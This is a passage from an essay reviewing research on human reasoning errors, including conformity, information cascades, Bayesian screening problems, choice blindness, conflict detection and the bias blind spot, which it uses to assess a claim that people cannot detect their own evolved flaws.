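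If human conformity evolved in this way, people should consult the majority mainly when they have little else to go on, which is a more sensible habit than the one Hart describes. But there is little evidence that people are conformists in this technical sense. Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, invited zoo visitors to write or draw answers on cards and varied how many of the cards already on display had writing or drawings. The displayed cards influenced visitors, but visitors did not exaggerate the majority's preference. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* questions whether conformist transmission has strong support, since simpler habits, such as copying certain individuals more than others, can produce the same pattern in a population.

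### How careful people can agree on a wrong answer

A group can also settle on a falsehood without any flaw in its members' reasoning. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on how this happens. In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore what they know privately because other people's choices seem like better evidence.

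In one thought experiment, a bag holds red and blue balls, with two thirds in one colour and one third in the other. Either colour is equally likely to be the more common one, and in this case it is red. People take turns to draw a ball, look at it secretly, put it back and announce which colour they think is more common. Everyone hears the earlier guesses but does not see the balls that others drew.

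Ada goes first and names the colour she drew, so she is right with probability 2/3. Ben can work out what she drew. If his ball matches, he agrees with her. If it does not, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. The chance that both are right is

2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9,

and the chance that both are wrong is

1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree. Cleo, who goes third, then knows that they drew different colours. Their evidence cancels out, so she is in the same position as Ada was.

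If Ada and Ben both say blue, Cleo should say blue whatever she draws. Their guesses favour blue by 5 to 2, while a red ball favours red by only 2 to 1. Since she would say blue in either case, her guess tells the fourth person nothing about her ball. The fourth person therefore has the same evidence to go on as Cleo did, and so does everyone after that. Disagreements only restart the process, so the chance that the group eventually gets stuck on the wrong colour is

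(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7,

or about 29%. One person guessing alone is wrong 33% of the time. A thousand people who listen to each other do barely better.

They would do far better to write down their guesses in secret and take a vote. In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed, in his jury theorem, that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With three voters who are each right 2/3 of the time, the majority is wrong in 7/27 of cases, or 26%, which is already lower than the endless queue's error rate. With 11 voters the figure is 12%, and with 101 it is about 0.03%.

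The voters also decide by consensus, so consensus itself cannot be the flaw. The queue fails because most of its members add no new evidence. Hart's remedy of discarding inconsistent or incoherent ideas would not help them, because the belief that "the bag is mostly blue" is coherent but false.

Cascades also lack the consistent direction that makes an error a bias. If the group started again, it might well settle on red. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a 2006 experiment with separate online music markets, in which people could see what earlier visitors had downloaded. Songs that became popular in one market often did not in another.

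Condorcet's theorem favours majority voting only when people decide independently and do better than chance, and *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* states the same two conditions for copying a majority. If something misleads everyone in the same direction, so that each voter is right only a third of the time, a vote among 101 of them will almost certainly give the wrong answer. This is a shared error, like the optimism of people planning a new kitchen. Keeping people's judgements separate prevents cascades but does not expose shared errors.

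### Too much trust in others, or too little

Experiments on estimation mostly find that people give other people's opinions too little weight, the opposite of what we would expect if trusting the group were the central human flaw. Typically, someone makes an estimate, sees another person's and may then revise their own. If both are equally well informed, it is sensible to average the two estimates, giving the other person's a weight of 0.5. *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty* reports an average weight of 0.37. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave other people's estimates about as much weight as their own, but twenty-year-olds gave them only about a quarter as much. The information from others always pointed towards the truth in that experiment, so giving it little weight made the adults less accurate.

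These results do not contradict Asch's. His subjects had to answer aloud in front of a unanimous group, whereas someone who revises an estimate privately does not risk embarrassment. Even under that pressure, Asch's subjects stuck to their own answers nearly two thirds of the time. People seem to defer too much in some settings and too little in others, so it is hard to describe their behaviour as a single bias towards consensus.

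Stubbornness can also help the group. Suppose Ben overrates his own draw and always announces it instead of tossing a coin, and the others know this. His guess then reveals exactly what he saw. The chance that the group gets stuck on the wrong colour falls from 29% to 24%, although Ben is no more accurate. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* offers a related explanation for why people discount others' opinions. In its model, those who form their own views are less accurate but gain influence, because people who learn from others need a variety of opinions.

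### Seeing conformity in other people

Hart also claims that people cannot see this flaw in themselves, and Asch's interviews give some support for this claim. Every subject who yielded underestimated how often he had done so. Subjects who had an ally liked him but denied that he was why they had stood firm.

Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) studied this blindness in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*. In one experiment, 44 Princeton students voted on 18 university proposals after reading whether a panel of fellow students supported each one. The researchers had assigned the panel's positions at random, so students who ignored it would have agreed with it about 9 times. The students actually agreed with it 10.55 times on average. Each student then saw their own voting record and one that supposedly belonged to another participant, which the researchers had made up to agree with the panel equally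 often. On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the panel's influence at 3.07 on themselves and 3.61 on the other person.

Nothing in the voting records justified this difference, but it isn't obvious which rating was wrong. The panel had shifted only about one and a half votes per student, so the students may have judged themselves fairly and the other person too harshly.

Pronin and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidence people use. Students judging themselves relied mostly on what they remembered thinking. When they judged the other person, they gave as much weight to the votes as to that person's thoughts. In another experiment, observers read the thoughts voters wrote down and still saw more influence from the voters' political party than the voters did. The difference therefore does not arise only because other people's thoughts are hidden.

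Vanity does not fully explain why people think they are less influenced than others. iPod owners said they had been less influenced by their classmates than the average student had, even after reading that this influence was good. *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (Plowman, 2020) repeated the study with iPhones and 287 students at another American university. These students rated themselves as less influenced than average but a close friend as about average, so they were not simply rating any individual as less influenced than the crowd.

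On this explanation, people miss their own conformity because they look for it in their thoughts, not because they conform. The same habit may hide their other biases too, and those around them can still see the conformity. Hart's "because of the flaw" fits better when people use agreement to check whether the group is right. The fiftieth person in the queue hears 49 guesses, but if the cascade began with Ada and Ben, the other 47 add no evidence. Anyone who treats all 49 as independent will be almost certain of a wrong answer, and will become more certain each time someone repeats it. According to *Majority rules*, a review of how people use majority opinion, people sometimes allow for this dependence and sometimes ignore it. They do make the mistake, then, but they can avoid it, as Asch's subjects showed when they suspected that the majority were following the first speaker.

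### "A feature, not a bug"

A commenter on Hart's post argued that humans are herd animals and that a herd of independent thinkers would break up, so following the group is "a feature, not a bug". Hart agreed that coordination had been vital for survival, but pointed out that our ancestors lived in many separate groups, so if one destroyed itself by following a bad idea, another could take its place. Humanity is now a single group in many respects, so a shared mistake could destroy everyone, and whatever took over might not be human.

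Competition between groups probably shaped human culture. Henrich and Boyd argue that conformity helped to keep neighbouring groups different even when people moved between them, and *Model 11*, part of a tutorial on cultural evolution, describes how more cooperative groups may then outcompete less cooperative ones. But a group's success in this competition is poor evidence that its beliefs are true. After 1820 the Nuer of southern Sudan conquered land from the neighbouring Dinka, and many Dinka adopted Nuer practices. The Nuer's kinship system could organise more people over a larger territory, which helps a group win wars whether or not its beliefs are true.

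Even so, Hart is right that separate groups offer some protection. Groups that fall into cascades will often settle on different answers, and their disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. A single worldwide group would lose that warning. People within one group can recover some of it by making their judgements before they hear anyone else's, or at least before they hear from the people they are most likely to follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, according to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders.

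## What makes a habit of thought a flaw

When Asch's subjects followed the majority, their answers were wrong, but their reasoning was not always bad. Whether they showed a flaw depends on the standard, which could be a true answer or sound reasoning. Writers on human error often leave the standard unstated. Pievani's list of human failings, for example, includes preferring a product that is 80% lean to one that is 20% fat, and queuing for hours to save a little on sugary, fatty snacks. Preferring the lean product is inconsistent because the two products are identical. Craving sugar and fat involves no inconsistency and probably helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now harms their health.

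### Four standards

People who call a habit of thought a flaw usually have one of four standards in mind:

- Logic and probability: do the person's beliefs and choices obey the rules of logic, probability theory and rational choice?
- Truth in the present environment: are the resulting beliefs true in the world where people now live?
- Success in the ancestral environment: did the habit help people's ancestors to survive and reproduce?
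- The best use of limited time and memory: could a mind with the same limits do better overall by thinking in some other way? Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call a mind "resource-rational" if it could not.

A habit can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a machine has two levers. On each turn exactly one of them pays a coin, the left one 70% of the time and the right one 30%, in random order. A player who always pulls left wins 70% of the time. But people tend to pull left on about 70% of turns and right on the rest, a habit that psychologists call probability matching. They win with probability

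0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

This is a mistake by the rules of rational choice. Yet the players seem to have learned how often each lever pays, so their beliefs about the levers are true. The habit may also have served their ancestors well. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has shown that natural selection could sustain matching, and competition for food may explain how. If ten birds all feed where there are 70 seeds and none where there are 30, each gets 7 seeds, and a bird that moves to the other place gets all 30. If seven birds feed at the richer place and three at the poorer, each gets 10 and none would gain by moving.

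Matching might even make the best use of limited time. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, in which people decide by imagining possible outcomes. If the left lever pays on 70% of turns and the right lever on the rest, a player who imagines one turn, based on past experience, and pulls the lever that pays in it will pull left 70% of the time. Imagining three turns and following the majority would raise the chance of winning from 58% to 61%. But if imagining a turn and pulling a lever each take a second, the quick player makes 30 pulls a minute and wins about 17 coins, while the careful one makes 15 pulls and wins about 9. Vul and colleagues found that imagining a single turn is best when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. More thought is worthwhile when the stakes are higher, and people move from matching towards the better option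 as the money increases.

This calculation assumes that the player has to imagine something before every pull. A player who remembered that left was better could pull it 60 times a minute and win about 42 coins. Whether matching is resource-rational therefore depends on what human minds can do and how quickly. Lieder and Griffiths accept that, to be resource-rational, a habit must be the best available under people's actual limits, which are hard to measure. They also warn that researchers who assume limits carelessly could explain away behaviour that really is irrational.

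They nevertheless propose redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from resource rationality rather than from logic or probability theory. On that definition, people who always underestimate how long a new kitchen will take might not be biased, if making a better estimate would take more effort than it saved. It seems clearer to say that they are biased, because their estimates are always too low, but that correcting the bias may not be worth the effort.

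Still, it makes little sense to blame a mind for falling short of a perfect one. *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* gives an example in which a limited memory helped. In 1993 Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to pick up grammatical relationships. The network missed core rules when it had an extensive memory from the start, but it learned more when Elman began with a memory of only a few words and then enlarged it.

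### Why evolutionary success is not enough

Some philosophers have hoped that natural selection would guarantee good reasoning, since animals with true beliefs generally cope better than animals with false ones. Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, attributes a version of this argument to Daniel Dennett and uses examples of rats and toads to answer it.

In experiments by John Garcia and colleagues, rats ate food with a distinctive flavour and then received enough radiation to make them ill. They avoided the flavour after one episode, and other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation followed the meal by up to 12 hours. If we can speak of a rat's beliefs, these rats wrongly believed that the food had made them ill. Stich suspects that most illness among wild rats does not come from food with a distinctive flavour either. If so, the habit of blaming the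 food usually produces false beliefs, but selection could still favour it, as error management theory would predict.

A habit that usually produces true beliefs can fail in new surroundings. One species of toad learns to avoid a noxious millipede after a single bad experience, but it will swallow small metal pellets rolled past it until it is too full to jump. Its way of choosing food works well where small things that roll past are edible.

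Stich objects to the alternative of defining rational reasoning as whatever natural selection favoured, which would mean that no habit it favoured could be irrational. He argues that this misses the point of the psychologists' experiments, which test whether people follow logic and probability theory, not whether their habits evolved. It would also be an odd standard to adopt, since hardly anyone would call using contraception an error of reasoning, even though couples who use it leave fewer descendants.

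### The screening problem

A problem about breast cancer screening shows how hard it can be to say where an error lies. Suppose 1% of the women screened have the disease. The test is positive for 80% of women with the disease and for 9.6% of women without it. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) cites David Eddy's 1982 report that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the probability at between 70% and 80%.

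Bayes' rule gives

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. The answer is easier to see with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 95 of the 990 others. Altogether 103 women test positive and 8 of them have cancer, so the probability is 8/103. Most positive results are false alarms because there are so many more healthy women.

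Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students wrote down their working, and an answer counted as correct only if both the number and the method were right. They answered 16% of the problems correctly when the information was given as percentages and 46% when it was given as counts. In a shorter version that did some of the arithmetic for the students, the figures were 28% and 50%.

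Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also report that physicians reached the correct answer 46% of the time when given counts, and that counts helped in all four diagnostic tasks. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found a lower average success rate with counts, 24%, compared with 4% with percentages. Counts therefore help a great deal, but most people still get the answer wrong.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attribute the improvement to evolution. Percentages became common only in the 19th century, whereas people have always been able to keep track of how often things happen. A physician who could not read might remember that, of the patients she had seen with a certain symptom, 8 had the disease and 95 did not. Those two numbers would be enough to estimate how likely a new patient with the symptom was to have the disease. On this view, testing people with percentages is like entering binary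 numbers into a calculator designed for decimal ones and concluding that it cannot multiply.

However, the results do not require an evolutionary explanation, because counts also make the calculation much shorter, which would help anyone, whatever conditions their ancestors lived in. In a second experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared statements about one person ("the probability is 1%") with statements about a group ("1% of women"). Students did no better with the group version, even though it also describes how often something happens. Both versions require the same arithmetic, so the results fit an explanation based on shorter calculations just as well as an evolutionary one.

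The students who succeeded only with counts could do the reasoning but could not convert percentages into a form they could use. That is a limitation, because patients and doctors often have to deal with percentages. But it is much smaller than an inability to reason about probability, and anyone who knows about it can get round it by imagining 1,000 women and turning the percentages into counts.

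### Linda the bank teller

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem raises the same question. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that 85% of respondents thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

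Perhaps people took "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she was not a feminist, a reasonable guess about what the experimenter meant. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and the error rate fell to 57%. Misunderstanding seems to explain some of the errors, but about two thirds remained. Asking about numbers of people also reduces the error, perhaps because it is easier to see that out of 100 women like Linda, the feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber the bank tellers.

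### Cohen's defence of ordinary reasoning

*Reason and Rationality*, a survey of the debate, describes a common interpretation of these experiments, which is that ordinary people lack the underlying ability to do many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple rules that lead to mistakes. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* that no experiment could show this.

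Cohen argued that the evidence for what counts as good reasoning has to come from people's intuitions about particular cases, such as whether one statement follows from another. Philosophers look for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these intuitions, and those principles are the norms of reasoning. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason must derive principles from the same intuitions in the same way. Cohen concluded that the two theories will be identical, so the ability cannot fall short of the norms.

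On this account, people can still make mistakes because they are tired, distracted or cannot hold enough in memory, much as fluent speakers make slips of the tongue. A wrong answer in an experiment does not show that someone's underlying ability is defective, just as a slip does not show that a speaker has the wrong grammar.

Even if Cohen is right, people could still have evolved flaws. If the limits of human memory regularly push judgements in one direction, that is a bias in the normal working of the mind, whether or not we call it a defect in the underlying ability.

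Stich attacks the comparison with grammar. People may differ in how they reason, just as French and Korean speakers have different grammars. If they do, Cohen has to say whose intuitions set the norms. If each person's intuitions set their own norms, any foolish inference would be correct for someone inclined to make it. Relying on the majority's intuitions is no better. Most people probably overlook regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that doesn't make them right to do so.

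Some errors also look very different from slips of the tongue, which people usually correct when someone points them out. In one version of the card puzzle, which only 5 of 128 university students solved, people had to say which hidden halves of four cards they needed to see to test a rule. Many chose a single card. The experimenters then had them uncover another card, which broke the rule. Many agreed that the rule was false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the card they chose.

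Stich proposes that experts should set the standard. Sensible people who find regression to the mean counterintuitive learn to distrust their intuition once they know that statisticians accept the principle. But experts can be wrong, and they can agree because they copied one another. The norm for the screening problem doesn't rest on intuition or expert opinion alone, because a clinic can follow up the women who tested positive and count how many have cancer. Not every norm can be tested so directly.

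### What abler reasoners tend to answer

The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West approached the dispute by looking at who gives which answer. People who understand a problem better should be more likely to give the textbook answer if it is right. But if psychologists have mistaken a sensible response for an error, there is no reason to expect more able students to avoid it.

In their studies, students with higher scores on the SAT, the American university admissions test, were generally more likely to give the textbook answer. Of 150 students who tried the Linda problem, about 81% made the usual error, and their average SAT score was 82 points lower than that of the students who avoided it. Higher-scoring students also did better on the abstract card puzzle. These results make it harder to defend the common answers as the more intelligent interpretation of the questions. But schooling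 may partly explain the results, since students who do well on admissions tests may also have learned more of what textbooks recommend.

A problem much like the screening one gave the opposite result. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 1 will have the disease and about 50 others will test positive, so the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is about 1/51, or 2%. Yet students who answered above 90% had higher ability than those who answered below 10%. Explaining the textbook reasoning to students did little to change their answers. Stanovich and West suspected that many students with low answers had not reached them by sound reasoning, because these students made less use of statistics in other problems.

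Counting the people shows that the textbook answer is right, although this result would be evidence against it if the views of abler students settled the matter. Ability is evidence about which answer is correct, but it can mislead. It also offers limited protection against error. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlation between intelligence and performance on probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring those figures shows that intelligence statistically accounts for only about 4% to 12% of the differences in performance between people.

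### Standards that people found

Anyone who says that people are biased relies on a standard that people found and can apply, at least in the cases the critic mentions. To show that physicians misjudge a positive test, for example, someone has to work out the right answer. Thomas Bayes and later mathematicians supplied the rule, psychologists applied it, and students who have never heard of it can often follow the answer when it is worked out by counting. Similarly, when Hart calls trust in the group a flaw, he relies on some standard that the group's beliefs fail to meet.

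This counts against the strongest version of Hart's argument, that no human method can reveal people's evolved flaws. The objection is more modest than the charge that the argument undermines itself, because someone can trust a count of 103 women and still doubt people's judgement about politics or their own motives.

Some flaws may still be undetected because nobody has worked out the standard that would reveal them. Before Bayes's essay appeared in 1763, for example, physicians who overestimated how strongly a symptom indicated a disease could not check their judgment against Bayes's rule, though they could have counted how many of their patients with the symptom had the disease.

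## What people can notice about their own errors

A physician who counts her patients can find out how far off her estimates are, but few people keep such records. To check a judgement, they usually think back over how they reached it. The second step of Hart's argument implies that this will not reveal their errors. To test that, psychologists have asked people why they made a choice, measured whether they hesitate when they make a mistake, and compared how biased people think they are with how biased they think others are.

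### Choosing between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, describes a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewer asked.

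Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes in other experiments. Some students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm and enthusiastic, and others watched the same man being cold and intolerant. Those who saw the cold version disliked him and found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were much the same in both versions. They then insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made his accent and mannerisms seem irritating.

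Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong about their reasons, because the researchers deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But the researchers were no better at predicting what would influence participants than participants were at reporting what had influenced them. Most of the things the researchers expected to have an effect had none, which they learned only by running the experiments.

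*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests the wrong thing. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings was a cause of that process, not part of it. A shopper who says she chose a pair because it felt smoother may be accurately reporting what she was thinking, even if it felt smoother only because she handled it last. This is a fair defence of introspection, but on this account introspection cannot tell a shopper whether her choice was biased, because it does not reveal what influenced her thinking.

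People do seem to know a good deal about what they deliberately weigh up, such as whether they care more about rent than about the length of a commute. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people choose between options that differed in several respects, such as homes to rent, and then say how they had chosen. The researchers worked out from the choices which method each person had used. The accuracy of people's reports varied considerably across the five studies, but it was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

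People have difficulty noticing influences that they do not weigh up, or do not think they should. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, working with a biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as working with an accurate one increased their accuracy, yet they reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

### Defending a choice they did not make

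The stocking study has another weakness. If position had made no difference, about a quarter of the shoppers would still have chosen the right-most pair, so some of those who denied its influence were probably right, though nobody can tell which ones. The same problem affects an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson had students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Memorising the pairs doubled the proportion who later gave a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave a related answer would have given it anyway, and the reasons they gave may well have been correct.

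In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

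Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including suspicions that came out in later interviews raised the figure to no more than 26%. People did no better when the two faces were very different. They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the choices they had made. Some explanations could only have been invented on the spot, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said that dark hair was the reason for the choice. Others applied to the original choice, as when someone shown a solemn face said she had chosen it for the smile. Johansson and Hall named the effect "choice blindness".

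Some participants may have noticed the swaps but been too polite or too puzzled to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that the interviews afterwards had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested it more thoroughly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which showed them the wrong photograph in 8 of 30 trials. They mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. The researchers then told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. They correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and on average wrongly picked out fewer than one pair each.

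Of the ten people who had said nothing about any of the swaps, nine explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for whatever appeared on the screen. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and the participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they mentioned the swap.

So when someone doesn't report a swap, that is poor evidence that they missed it. But when Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with black-and-white photographs of faces, as in the original study, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. They may have noticed some of the others and then forgotten which faces were involved, since people are bad at remembering strangers' faces, but many may have gone unnoticed. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people continue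 to miss false feedback about their choices even when told to look out for it, which politeness cannot explain.

How often people notice a swap depends heavily on the materials and the method. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In a Singapore study, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people caught about 17% of swaps immediately, but three quarters of the participants had reported a problem by the time the researchers asked a general question about the task.

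Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, raised the detection rate to 80% with an interview. The interviewer handed over the photograph face down and helped the participant relive the moment of choosing, including what they had seen and felt. They conclude that people can gain access to their decisions if they learn how. But the interview may also have helped simply because spending several minutes describing a face from memory makes it easier to see that the photograph shows someone else.

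These experiments show that people can produce convincing reasons for a choice whether or not those reasons had anything to do with it. So when people check a judgement by asking themselves whether they can justify it, the check is worthless if they could have justified the opposite judgement just as easily. The experiments do not show that people have no idea why they choose things.

### A doubt that does not name the error

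People sometimes hesitate before giving a wrong answer. The psychologist Wim De Neys has long studied this hesitation, which he calls conflict detection. One problem that he and Tamara Glumicic used in 2008 goes roughly like this. Four men and 996 women took part in a study. Jo, a participant picked at random, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree and likes to go out drinking beer on Friday nights. Is Jo more likely to be a man or a woman?

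Most people say a man. But before anyone reads the description, the odds are 249 to 1 in favour of a woman. To make the two equally likely, the description would have to fit men 249 times as well as it fits women, which it surely doesn't.

To find out whether people sense the conflict, the researchers compared the original problem with a version in which the numbers and the description support the same answer, for example with 996 men. If people ignore the numbers entirely, the two versions should feel the same. But those who gave the stereotyped answer took longer when the numbers and the description conflicted. They also looked back at the numbers more often and remembered them better in a surprise test, though they seldom mentioned them when thinking aloud. Later studies found differences between the versions in brain activity and in how much people's skin sweated.

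De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé measured confidence more directly in 2013. They told 248 students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. Most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which only about a fifth of the students gave. The students also answered an easy version about a magazine and a banana, which included the price of the magazine. Those who said "10 cents" were noticeably less sure of that answer than of their answer to the easy version, but they were still more than 80% sure on average.

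The comparison is disputable because the bat puzzle also requires harder arithmetic than the easy version. A student might feel less sure of any answer to a harder question, without sensing that this particular answer is wrong. This objection applies less to the problem about Jo because both versions have the same length and structure.

Other researchers doubt that people who answer wrongly have any inkling of the right answer. In 2016 Eoin Travers, Jonathan Rolison and Aidan Feeney tracked people's mouse movements as they solved puzzles like the one about the bat by clicking on one of several answers. People who chose the right answer tended to move towards the tempting one first, but those who chose the tempting answer showed no detectable pull towards the right one. In a 2017 eye-tracking study, André Mata and colleagues found that people who answered wrongly had paid less attention to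 the conflicting parts of the problem, and were worse at telling problems with a conflict from those without one. De Neys and his colleagues also accept that some people who give biased answers show no sign of doubt.

These results are compatible if the doubt is real but vague. At most, people can infer from it that the problem deserves another look, but not what is wrong, which direction the error lies in, or what the right answer is. They may not be able to infer even that much, because researchers detect the doubt by comparing answers to two versions of a problem, and a person in ordinary life faces only one. Someone who feels 80% sure cannot tell whether that is low for them without something similar to compare it with.

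The signal also seems to depend on knowing, at least dimly, the principle that the answer breaks. Anyone who reads about 996 women knows that numbers matter, and so has a reason to feel uneasy about saying that Jo is a man. The shoppers had no such reason to feel uneasy about the right-most stockings, and people planning a new kitchen may not have in mind any rule that their estimate breaks. The doubt that De Neys studies is therefore evidence that people sometimes notice their errors, but it will probably be weakest for the biases that nobody has taught them to expect.

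### Less biased than everyone else

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross asked people to read short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and to rate how much they and the average American showed each one. Participants rated themselves as less biased. Students also thought they were less biased than others in their seminar, and travellers at an airport thought the same about the other people there. Pronin, Lin and Ross called this the bias blind spot.

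They also had students compare themselves with their peers on qualities such as dependability and selfishness. The researchers then explained that most people rate themselves too favourably in such comparisons, and asked the students how accurate their own ratings had been. A large majority of those who had rated themselves better than average said their ratings were accurate or too modest.

These studies were small, with 24 to 91 participants each, and the effect was clear for only some of the biases. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the studies with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. They publicly registered their plans before collecting the data. They found the blind spot again, and the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was about one standard deviation,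 which psychologists consider large.

Pronin and her colleagues predicted no such gap for familiar failings such as procrastination and fear of public speaking, because people can easily notice these in themselves. The original study found none, but Chandrashekar and colleagues found a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. This was still clearly smaller than the gap for biases, as the theory suggests it should be.

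### Searching one's thoughts for bias

The theory behind that prediction appears in Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*. It runs as follows:

1. Most biases work without the person's awareness. A doctor who has accepted gifts from a drug company does not think, "I will prescribe this because of the gifts."
2. When someone asks the doctor whether the gifts had any influence, the doctor searches his thoughts and motives for signs of it.
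3. He finds none. He remembers thinking about the patient.
4. He concludes that the gifts had no influence.
5. He cannot search another doctor's thoughts, so he judges her by what she does and by what he believes about people in general. He knows that gifts tend to influence people, and concludes that they probably influenced her.

The mistake comes between the third step and the fourth. Finding no trace of bias is evidence of being unbiased only if biased people are more likely than unbiased people to find one. If biased and unbiased doctors both remember thinking only about the patient, the search should not change how much the doctor suspects himself of bias.

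Part of the difference between steps 2 and 5 is unavoidable, since people cannot observe each other's thoughts. But Pronin cites evidence that people also consider their own thoughts more revealing than other people's, and the experiments on conformity supported this. When researchers taught participants how little introspection reveals about bias, the blind spot disappeared. If that result is reliable, people can learn to distrust introspection as a way of finding their biases, though knowing that they are probably biased is far from enough to correct the bias.

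Disagreement also leads people to see bias in others. People tend to assume that they see things as they are, so when someone with the same facts reaches a different conclusion, bias seems the natural explanation. American students thought President Bush was more biased by self-interest if they disagreed with his decision to invade Iraq than if they agreed with it. Other people are therefore less useful for detecting bias than the introspection account might suggest. They may notice a real bias that the biased person has missed, but they will also accuse people of bias merely for disagreeing with them.

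### What the participants had just read

Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection account in a larger study and ended up doubting it. Their two experiments had 1,057 participants from Canada and the United States and covered 18 biases. In the first experiment, people rated their own bias at 4.20 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the average respondent's at 4.73. In the second, which separated the two sets of ratings with other tasks, the figures were 4.36 and 4.84. The blind spot appeared for all 18 biases.

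In the second experiment, participants also reported how they had made their ratings. According to an earlier study by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people rely mainly on introspection when judging themselves and on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel and colleagues found that people said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. Those who favoured introspection more for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people.

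The 1% counts against the introspection account, but less than it seems to, because it concerns only why some people have larger blind spots than others. If nearly everyone overvalued introspection to a similar degree, this could cause the whole average gap and still explain hardly any of the differences between people. The participants also had to report their own mental strategies, and Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt that people can do this well.

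Mandel and colleagues found the most support for an explanation in which the blind spot is largely a product of the questionnaire and involves no failure of self-knowledge. In these studies, participants read that people show a certain bias, then rate how much the average respondent shows it and how much they do. People normally assume that what a researcher tells them is true and relevant, so it would be odd for them to answer that the average respondent does not show the bias. But they have read nothing about themselves in particular.

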